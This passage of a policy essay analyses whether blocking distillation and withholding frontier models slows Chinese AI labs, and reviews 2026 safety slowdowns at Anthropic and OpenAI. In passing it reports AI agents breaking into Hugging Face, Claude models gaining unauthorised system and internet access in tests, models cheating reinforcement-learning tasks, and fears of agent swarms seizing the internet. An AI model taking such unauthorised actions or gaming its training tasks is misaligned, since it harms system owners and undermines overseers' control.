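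Distinguishing copying from fraud answers much of this objection, but a badly written law might not make that distinction. Lambert fears vague rules that make it legally risky to use a Chinese model whose developer copied Claude, though he doesn't expect Congress to ban open models outright. American academics and small companies rely heavily on such Chinese models, and he thinks replacements with a real community of users would take at least six months to build. By then, many researchers might have moved to closed systems or other subjects.

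The leading developers also built their models on other people's work, including an enormous body of human writing, published research, open-source software and their users' data. Sokhansanj warns that if they could draw on all this and also block others from training on their models' outputs, a few companies would dominate AI even more. Johnson (2026) notes in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that ownership of the data in AI systems is also in dispute. These are good reasons not to create a new property right in outputs, but weaker reasons not to close false accounts, since a company can refuse to serve a customer without owning what the customer learns. In China, a commentary from Fudan University interprets the American measures as a sign of unease about Chinese progress, especially in open-source models.

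Kevin Xu's objection is the most relevant to a pause. In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, he suggests that letting some distillation continue may be a good way to keep a competitor behind. A company that relies on copying doesn't learn to do without it. If the Americans cut it off, it would have to develop its own methods and might become a stronger rival. Lambert describes the choice as weighing a short-term lead against the risk of a better competitor later.

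The choice therefore depends on when the lead matters. CNAS thinks AI may soon speed up AI research, which would make the advances that followers copy now more valuable than usual. A "temporary setback" for followers might last long enough if the dangerous period comes within a year or two, but Xu's advice looks better if that period is five years away.

### How much time blocking could buy

Nobody has measured how much a crackdown would lengthen the American lead. CNAS estimates that testing this directly, by training a Chinese model with and without copied data, would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today. The earlier worked example can show the rough size of the effect. In that example, the follower moves at speed h + k × gap. With h = 0.2 and a six-month lag, it would need 12.1 months to catch a halted leader.

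Suppose that distillation is a share d of all copying and that the new measures remove a share b of its benefit. The copying rate k falls to k × (1 − db). With d = 0.5 and b = 0.9, it falls to 55% of its old value. The lead eventually grows from 6 months to 6 / 0.55, or 10.9 months, but it grows slowly because it can widen only by the difference between the leader's speed and the follower's. The fourth column shows how long a leader could halt after a year of blocking. The last column shows the catch-up time if the follower replaces everything it has lost with its own research and so stays six months behind.

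| Distillation's share of copying | Share of its benefit removed | Lead after a year (months) | Catch-up time, no replacement (months) | Catch-up time, full replacement (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 6.4 | 12.9 | 10.9 |
| 25% | 90% | 7.2 | 15.1 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 30% | 6.8 | 13.9 | 10.1 |
| 50% | 90% | 8.9 | 19.7 | 7.9 |

The 30% rows roughly describe what happens if Anthropic blocks 90% of the benefit of copying its models, OpenAI and Google do nothing, and copiers had been learning equally from all three. They also assume that copiers don't send more requests to OpenAI and Google instead, which could eliminate the gain. The 90% rows assume that OpenAI and Google match Anthropic's results and that the benefit of copying falls as much as the volume, which is optimistic. They also assume that no Chinese developer gets through and releases an open-weight model for the others to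 learn from.

On these assumptions, a year of blocking adds between about two weeks and three months to the lead. If the follower's homegrown share is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the best-case lead falls from 8.9 months to 8.1. Catch-up time could change by more in either direction. The strictest crackdown adds nearly eight months to it if followers don't adapt and cuts about four if they adapt completely.

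Real followers would probably fall somewhere in between, moving closer to full replacement over time. A leader that wants to pause would therefore gain most from a crackdown that begins shortly before the pause or at the same time. In the last row's scenario, a leader that halted on the day the blocking began would stay ahead for 15.9 months instead of 12.1, as long as the follower hadn't yet found a replacement. But if the leader cracks down years before it pauses, its rivals may have learned to do their own research by then.

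## What happened when a leading model was withheld

In 2026, Anthropic withheld its best model from the public for about two months, which also kept it from most copiers. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, because it feared hackers would misuse the model. A Chinese company that wanted to train on the model's answers couldn't simply open a false account, as it could with Anthropic's public models. If followers need to copy new releases to keep up, they should have fallen further behind during those two months.

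### How long the model was out of reach

More than 40 organisations got access to Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software and open-source software. Anthropic gave them up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, it planned to charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*.

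Followers soon had good substitutes for Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which came close to it in general ability, on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking, and Claude Fable 5, which the public could use with limits on some AI development work. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, with extra safety training. If so, anyone who copied Fable 5 was indirectly copying Mythos Preview.

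Followers had no access to the model for the 63 days between the announcement and the release of Fable 5. That is shorter than a full training run, which takes about three months. Anthropic's staff had been able to use a version of the model since 24 February.

### How to measure a lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the model's capability C, the test's difficulty D and a slope s, which reflects how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones:

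expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty scores 73%. Epoch AI fits capability, difficulty and slope for all models and tests together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

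scaling01 uses two methods to convert scores into months, because a follower's model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier model from the leader. The first uses the leader's models that scored just below and just above the follower's. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, scored between two OpenAI models from 5 February and 5 March, which puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The second fits a trend line to each country's best models and measures the time between the lines. This is less sensitive to release dates but can hide a sudden change of pace.

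Both methods measure the calendar lag. Another approach is to project when the Chinese trend line will reach the leader's present score. This projection doesn't measure the catch-up time after a halt, because the Chinese trend comes from years in which American companies kept releasing models that Chinese developers could learn from.

The table shows scaling01's results for Kimi K3, including some based on another index, by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

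| Measure | Months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch index, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch index, trend lines | 6.1 |
| Epoch index, from Mythos Preview's announcement until the Chinese trend reaches its level | 11 |

The two indexes give different results mainly because they use different tests. Agent work and short programming tasks, which Kimi K3 does well, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index includes very hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Even Epoch AI's index may overstate the abilities of Chinese models, since there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to do well on tests.

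Percentages are an even worse way to measure the gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Kimi K3 later scored 158 on the Epoch index, also 3% below Fable 5's 163, but that percentage is meaningless because the index has no natural zero. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gap is about four months of progress.

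Most current estimates put Chinese models three to nine months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. It puts the best open-weight models an average of four months behind since January 2026, although the frontier, at its usual pace, would take nearly seven months to advance by the average gap of 8 points. In April, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be up to nine months.

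### Whether Chinese models matched Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview's score on the Epoch index is usually given as about 161, but this is an outside estimate, since Epoch AI hadn't scored the model when people calculated it. In *How good is Mythos?*, pointestimate got 160.4 using Epoch AI's own choice of tests and 161.5 using a slightly different set. scaling01 also got 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. If Chinese models still hadn't reached 161 nearly seven months after the announcement, that might suggest withholding worked, but the comparison would depend on these estimates.

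Anthropic publishes its own version of the index, which also puts Mythos Preview at about 161. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that this version isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's because it includes Anthropic's internal tests.

Epoch AI's data support the claim for the first few weeks. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, more than nine points below Mythos Preview's 161. In July, scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's score at 155.5 from early test results. SCSP later reported 158, but that figure isn't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 161 because Epoch AI recalculates all its scores as new results come in. Fable 5 rose from 160 in scaling01's article to 163 in SCSP's figures, and Mythos Preview would probably have risen by a similar amount. Kimi K3 was about five points behind Fable 5 in both sets of figures.

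The claim is harder to rely on for October. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on the 23rd, six and a half months after Anthropic's announcement. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that on a third index Moonshot took 93 days to match an American model. Counting back from the launch, that model would have come out around 22 July, six weeks after Fable 5. The American model may have been weaker than Fable 5, so this doesn't prove that Moonshot had matched Mythos Preview.

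Even if the claim is true, it isn't surprising. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would reach 161 in late December and that the overall Chinese trend would reach it the following March. On the ordinary trend, neither would get there by early November.

### Whether the gap grew

A better test is whether Chinese models fell further behind than usual. The first four rows of this table use Epoch AI's scores as of May, except the Mythos Preview estimate. The last row uses scaling01's figures.

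| Date | Leading American model | Leading Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 7.7 |
| 7 April 2026, public models only | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | GLM-5.1, 149.9 | 7.8 |
| 7 April 2026, with Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, about 161 | GLM-5.1, 149.9 | about 11 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | 7.8 |
| 16 July 2026 | Fable 5, 160 | Kimi K3, 155.5 | 4.5 |

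The gap between public models stayed the same in April and was smaller by July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) claimed much more than these numbers justify, but the numbers certainly don't show that followers were short of material. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3's preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

This doesn't refute the view that followers depend on new releases, because Anthropic's restriction deprived them of so little. The earlier worked example, a follower six months behind with a homegrown share of 0.2, gives a rough idea of the effect to expect. That follower copies about 13% of the gap each month. Before 23 April the best public model was 3.3 points below Mythos Preview, or 2.8 months of progress. After GPT-5.5 Pro came out, the difference was about 1.7 points, or 1.4 months. By 9 June the follower would have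 lost about half a month of progress, or 0.6 points, compared with where it would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone. A follower that could only copy would have lost 0.7 points. These effects would be too small to detect, because the 90% interval around Kimi K3's score is more than four points wide.

### Hacking ability

Withholding should have mattered more for hacking, where Mythos Preview was further ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

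In May, pointestimate had found the two models essentially tied. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the disagreement. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in ability, and several of the older tests were too easy to separate the two models. Newer tests of exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack, showed Mythos Preview clearly ahead. Its advantage at finding flaws is less certain. A rival copying GPT-5.5 could therefore have gained much of Mythos Preview's security ability, but less of its ability to write exploits.

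Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on hacking tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats this gap as support for the accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude. A distilled model does tend to be weakest at whatever the original model refuses to demonstrate. But CAISI based Kimi K3's hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, all about exploit development. Moonshot may also not have cared much about hacking, as none of the 35 benchmark results it published for Kimi K3 concerned security.

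Evidence from other Chinese models points the other way, since their lag in hacking shrank even though the best hacking model was off limits. The British government's AI Security Institute tested two of them and found them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Clark (2026) adds in *Import AI 465* that on 70 narrow hacking tests GLM-5.2 was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier, and that the lag was a bit longer on long simulated attacks. The Chinese developers were still catching up with models from before Mythos Preview, all of which they could query.

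### Chips and leaks

A shortage of chips could also keep Chinese models behind. Mythos Preview is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters, according to scaling01, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. A company without enough chips to train or run a model of that size would struggle to match it, even with unlimited access to its answers. Ahmed attributes the growing Chinese lag to export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. All three factors were present in 2026, so we can't tell from the lag alone how much each contributed.

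If someone reached Mythos Preview through a partner's account or stolen credentials and passed its answers to a follower, that could only have helped the follower. Such access therefore can't explain why Chinese models stayed behind, but it could hide some of the benefit of withholding the model. Price would not have been much of an obstacle, since four billion tokens, about what it took to distil R1, would cost $500,000 at Anthropic's planned rate for output. But with so few authorised customers, Anthropic would have had a better chance of noticing such access than it does with its public models.

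### Withholding while research continues

The case is better evidence about how far a company's private models can run ahead of its public ones. On 7 April Anthropic's best public model, Opus 4.6, scored 155.3. Mythos Preview scored nearly six points higher, equal to about five months of progress at the usual rate. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up in July partly because American companies were similarly holding back their most capable models.

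The episode also shows how little one company can achieve by withholding a model on its own. OpenAI, a near-peer rival, was already finishing a similar model when Anthropic made its announcement. It didn't need Mythos Preview's outputs, and followers could copy OpenAI's public releases, which were almost as good. Anthropic also said publicly what its model could do, so followers learned that such abilities were possible. A Chinese commentary translated by ChinaTalk describes a possible future that is much harsher, in which companies stop selling their best models altogether. Trailing laboratories would then be unable to distil those models and would find it increasingly difficult even to learn how they work. That would require all the leading companies to withhold their models, and for much longer than 63 days.

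Anthropic got some safety benefit from the delay. Epoch AI counted serious software flaws reported by 21 notable organisations and found that the count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some of the increase probably came from the money Anthropic and others were spending on the search, since older models could already find many flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program.

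We can't learn much from this about a pause in research, because nobody paused. Anthropic had a successor ready in nine weeks, and its rivals kept working too. Chinese developers also still had plenty to learn from public American models. In April the best of those was nearly eight points ahead of the best Chinese model, which is more than six months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. A pause would have to last long enough for Chinese developers to close most of that gap before anyone could see whether followers slow down when they run out of things to copy.

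## What leading laboratories did when they slowed down

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it delayed a release but continued its research. In the same year, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some, but not all, of their training for safety reasons. Both companies had already written down how their rivals' behaviour might change their plans.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy on AI abilities that could cause severe harm. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust the policy's requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

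Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. Under it, a single careless company could lower the standards of the others, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met its own conditions.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Its old policy implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep the risks of its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that promise. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

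The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
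- Every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Under the first commitment, caution depends on the size of the lead, much as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A follower that copies quickly could end the delay early. If a rival had a similar model almost ready, the commitment would not apply at all.

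Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the old promise to pause was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. They still regret the change, because a company that breaks a promise to pause attracts far more attention than one that publishes a worrying risk report. They also fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause.

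In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change mainly as a matter of trust, since Anthropic had gone back on earlier commitments. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

### The letter and the summer slowdowns

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a week later the statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared. Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording and that he had talked to White House officials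 about the need to slow down.

Support for the letter was much stronger at Anthropic than at OpenAI or Google. By the evening of 28 July, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, according to statistics in Mowshowitz's post on the letter. These figures are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

OpenAI was already slowing down, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the break-in, the company barred its frontier models from any research-cluster job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

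On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. It said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this could be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models because of such abilities. On 18 August many Astra jobs and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run were still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

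The written policy evidently had some effect on OpenAI's decision. The company tightened its requirements and said it would expand the framework, though it could have cited its rivals as a reason to relax the requirements.

On 14 August Anthropic said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August it disclosed that it had stopped some work too. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three tests, and in a fourth case Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a British government test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended higher-risk reinforcement-learning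 environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August.

Anthropic also revealed an earlier slowdown. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month, because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It found problems in over 10% of the environments it was using, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. In the same period it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused work on most new product features. Most of these teams had met their targets by early summer.

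### Amodei's plan and the antitrust suit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei's reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face break-in showed what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

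Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Now, in Amodei's view, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
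2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step by itself and has since begun working with such evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh suggest the same kind of access so that rivals can check on each other. The second step matters most for near-peer rivals, but American antitrust law complicates it, because a company may decide alone to produce less, while an agreement between competitors to do so can be illegal. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

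On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

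Executives who say similar things in public haven't necessarily agreed to anything, so the suit may fail. It could still discourage the companies from discussing dates and limits, which they would need to do if each will slow down only if the others do. A law that imposed the same limits on all of them would avoid this problem, because the companies wouldn't need their own agreement.

### Anthropic's November measures

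*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed such a law on 30 November. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance, and it would pace frontier development as a whole. Amodei still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

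Anthropic announced two slowdowns at the same time, one of which is a trial waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). This is a much shorter version of the AI Futures Project's proposed rule, under which the wait might be nine months. Fourteen days is probably too short for outsiders to use a model before Anthropic's own researchers can. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

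The other measure is a delay in pretraining Anthropic's next model of at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By his account, they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so the delay uses up a smaller share of that lead.

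Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on LessWrong, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. A third suspected that Anthropic worried less about Chinese developers catching up now that it had made distillation harder. The timing is consistent with this, since Anthropic reported its new defences in October, but nobody at Anthropic is known to have given it as a reason.

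### What the slowdowns cost

| Slowdown | What stopped | How long | What continued | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring | Changes to reinforcement-learning environments; most new product features | About a month; until early summer for most teams | Releases, including Fable 5 on 9 June | None in revenue |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on models for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks; still on hold on 18 August | Smaller training runs, evaluations, products | Delays to research, extra monitoring |
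| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments; hacking tests | Several weeks | Lower-risk training | None yet |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Work on existing models | Too early to tell |

Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by mid-August, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). It might have risen faster if 150 engineers had stayed on product work, but the freeze didn't drive away large numbers of customers.

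OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Its new monitoring will continue after the pause, and OpenAI estimates that this needs about 20% as much compute as the model use it checks. The company therefore has to buy more chips or do less research with the ones it has.

OpenAI delayed Astra only briefly, releasing it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it would slow development. Five days later it revealed that a stronger unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

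OpenAI didn't lose its place either. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about six points above Fable 5. No model beat that score until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, which scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. By 17 November, Epoch AI had found that OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was roughly level with Fable 5.2. OpenAI, which had publicly halted its training in August, therefore led for two months and then lost first place for about a week.

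The halt may still have set OpenAI back. The company had probably done most of the work on Astra before the halt, so Astra's score is weak evidence of the halt's effect. The postponed run would have contributed to a later model, and nobody outside the company knows how good that model would have been by now. The index rose about eleven points between June and November, roughly twice its usual pace. At that pace, losing a few weeks could matter more than it used to and still be hard to see in the scores.

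Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, was also slowing down at nearly the same time, so it couldn't take full advantage of OpenAI's slowdown. Companies can choose when to slow down, and they presumably prefer times when they would lose little by it.

Both companies had reasons to make the pauses sound serious. They were preparing to sell shares to the public and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, as Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

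Slowing down may help a company compete for staff. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that competitors became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates told them this was their reason.

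Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but doesn't think it justifies Anthropic's strategy. To set an example from the front, Anthropic has to race, which pushes others to go faster. If even its best practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the example isn't worth the added speed.

### Near-peer rivals and copiers

A leader loses more ground in a short halt to a near-peer rival than to a follower that copies it. If the leader stops completely for one month, a near-peer moving at the same speed gains a full month, which the leader regains only if the rival slows down or the leader speeds up.

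A copier gains nearly as much at first, but the gain is temporary. In the earlier worked example, with a six-month lead and a homegrown share of 0.2, a one-month halt cuts the lead to about 5.1 months. The follower then has less to copy, so it advances more slowly than the leader once the leader restarts. The leader regains half of the lost lead in about five months. If copying runs at full speed, the lead falls to five months and stays there until the follower reaches the point where the leader halted. The follower then has to wait for newer releases to copy, and the lead returns to about six months.

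This is a reason for a leader to worry less about Chinese copiers when considering a pause of a few weeks, but not a long one.

The slowdowns of 2026 did little to hinder copiers, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models during the two-week halt. The delay to Astra could have hindered them more. If OpenAI would otherwise have released Astra on 7 August, the follower in the worked example would have lost about 0.6 months of progress by 3 September. It would have lost about as much from the withholding of Mythos Preview, and either loss would be equally hard to detect.

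The American government interrupted access more abruptly. Soon after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out in June, Anthropic had to suspend both for several weeks to comply with export controls. Nolan reports that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's suspension left Moonshot even less time to learn from Fable 5 before announcing Kimi K3, though Moonshot could still use earlier American models.

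### Whether leaders would gain from a coordinated slowdown

Some critics think the leading companies want everyone to slow down because a slowdown would protect their position. The blog Live in the Future argues that a coordinated pause would freeze the market just when Anthropic led in revenue, valuation and the share of its code that AI wrote. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get rules that only it can easily follow. Sacks also thinks a testing agency would create long queues and handicap America against China, which wouldn't adopt the same limits.

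Amodei replies that it depends on the rules. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported apply only to the most advanced models, or exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. They would slow the leaders without restricting smaller competitors. Kahn adds that large chains can meet restaurant safety rules more easily, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

Critics are right that a coordinated slowdown favours whoever is ahead when it starts. Exemptions address this problem better for small companies than for near-peer rivals. A company a few months behind Anthropic would be subject to the same speed limit and could find it harder to overtake. But by mid-November Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level on the Epoch index, so a slowdown starting then would not have favoured either of them over the other.

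Live in the Future itself estimates that a six-month coordinated slowdown would also cost the frontier companies over $60 billion in annual revenue. If the agreement covered only American companies, Chinese followers could use the time to catch up, and the leaders would lose some of the advantage that critics say the leaders want to protect. Anthropic's November delay is harder still to explain as an attempt to freeze a lead, because no rival has to match it. The delay may help Anthropic win support for a law that binds its rivals too, but until such a law passes, OpenAI can use those six weeks to get ahead.

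## Imitation costs and the hydrogen bomb as precedents

Companies copied each other's products long before anyone distilled an AI model, and economists have measured the cost. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They counted all of an imitator's spending before its version goes on sale, including research, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment, and starting up production and marketing. They measured imitation time from the start of the imitator's research to the launch of its product.

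On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. But in about half the cases, it cost less than 40% or more than 90% as much. In roughly one case in seven, the imitator spent at least as much as the innovator, often because the innovator had know-how that its rivals lacked.

Distillation looks far cheaper than this. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run in *s1* cost about $14, against about $202,000 for R1-Zero. But the $14 leaves out Alibaba's base model, the researchers' time and the teacher's answers, and the resulting model was weaker and had no business built around it. A figure comparable to the 65% would cover everything a follower spends up to the launch of a rival product. The closest available comparison comes from Epoch AI, which found a more than tenfold gap in compute spending between Anthropic and two Chinese followers. This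 also puts the followers' spending far below 65% of the leader's, but it leaves out all other costs, and the followers' models were behind Anthropic's.

The times aren't comparable either. R1 came out four months after o1, but about a year or more after DeepSeek began its own research.

These ratios also can't show whether an imitator would have slowed down if the innovator had stopped. The best-documented argument over that question is about the hydrogen bomb.

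### The choice in 1949

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the American government considered two responses. It could expand its existing programme, with more nuclear material and better fission bombs, or it could do this and also rush to develop the "Super", a fusion bomb that might be 1,000 times as powerful.

In October a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission to expand the existing programme but not to develop the hydrogen bomb. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, so it wasn't relying on the project to fail. Most members wanted an unconditional promise not to build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to hold back and invite other countries to make the same pledge. The committee knew that the Soviet Union might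 go ahead anyway, but thought that America's stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate answer.

The physicist Edward Teller and other supporters of the hydrogen bomb replied that the Soviet Union would eventually succeed in building one, and that restraint would at best make the United States a second-class power. President Truman sided with them on 31 January 1950. Their argument is close to the one against slowing down AI, particularly in its premises that followers won't stop and that it would be worse if a follower took the lead.

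### York's alternative histories

In his 1975 article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and that the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs.

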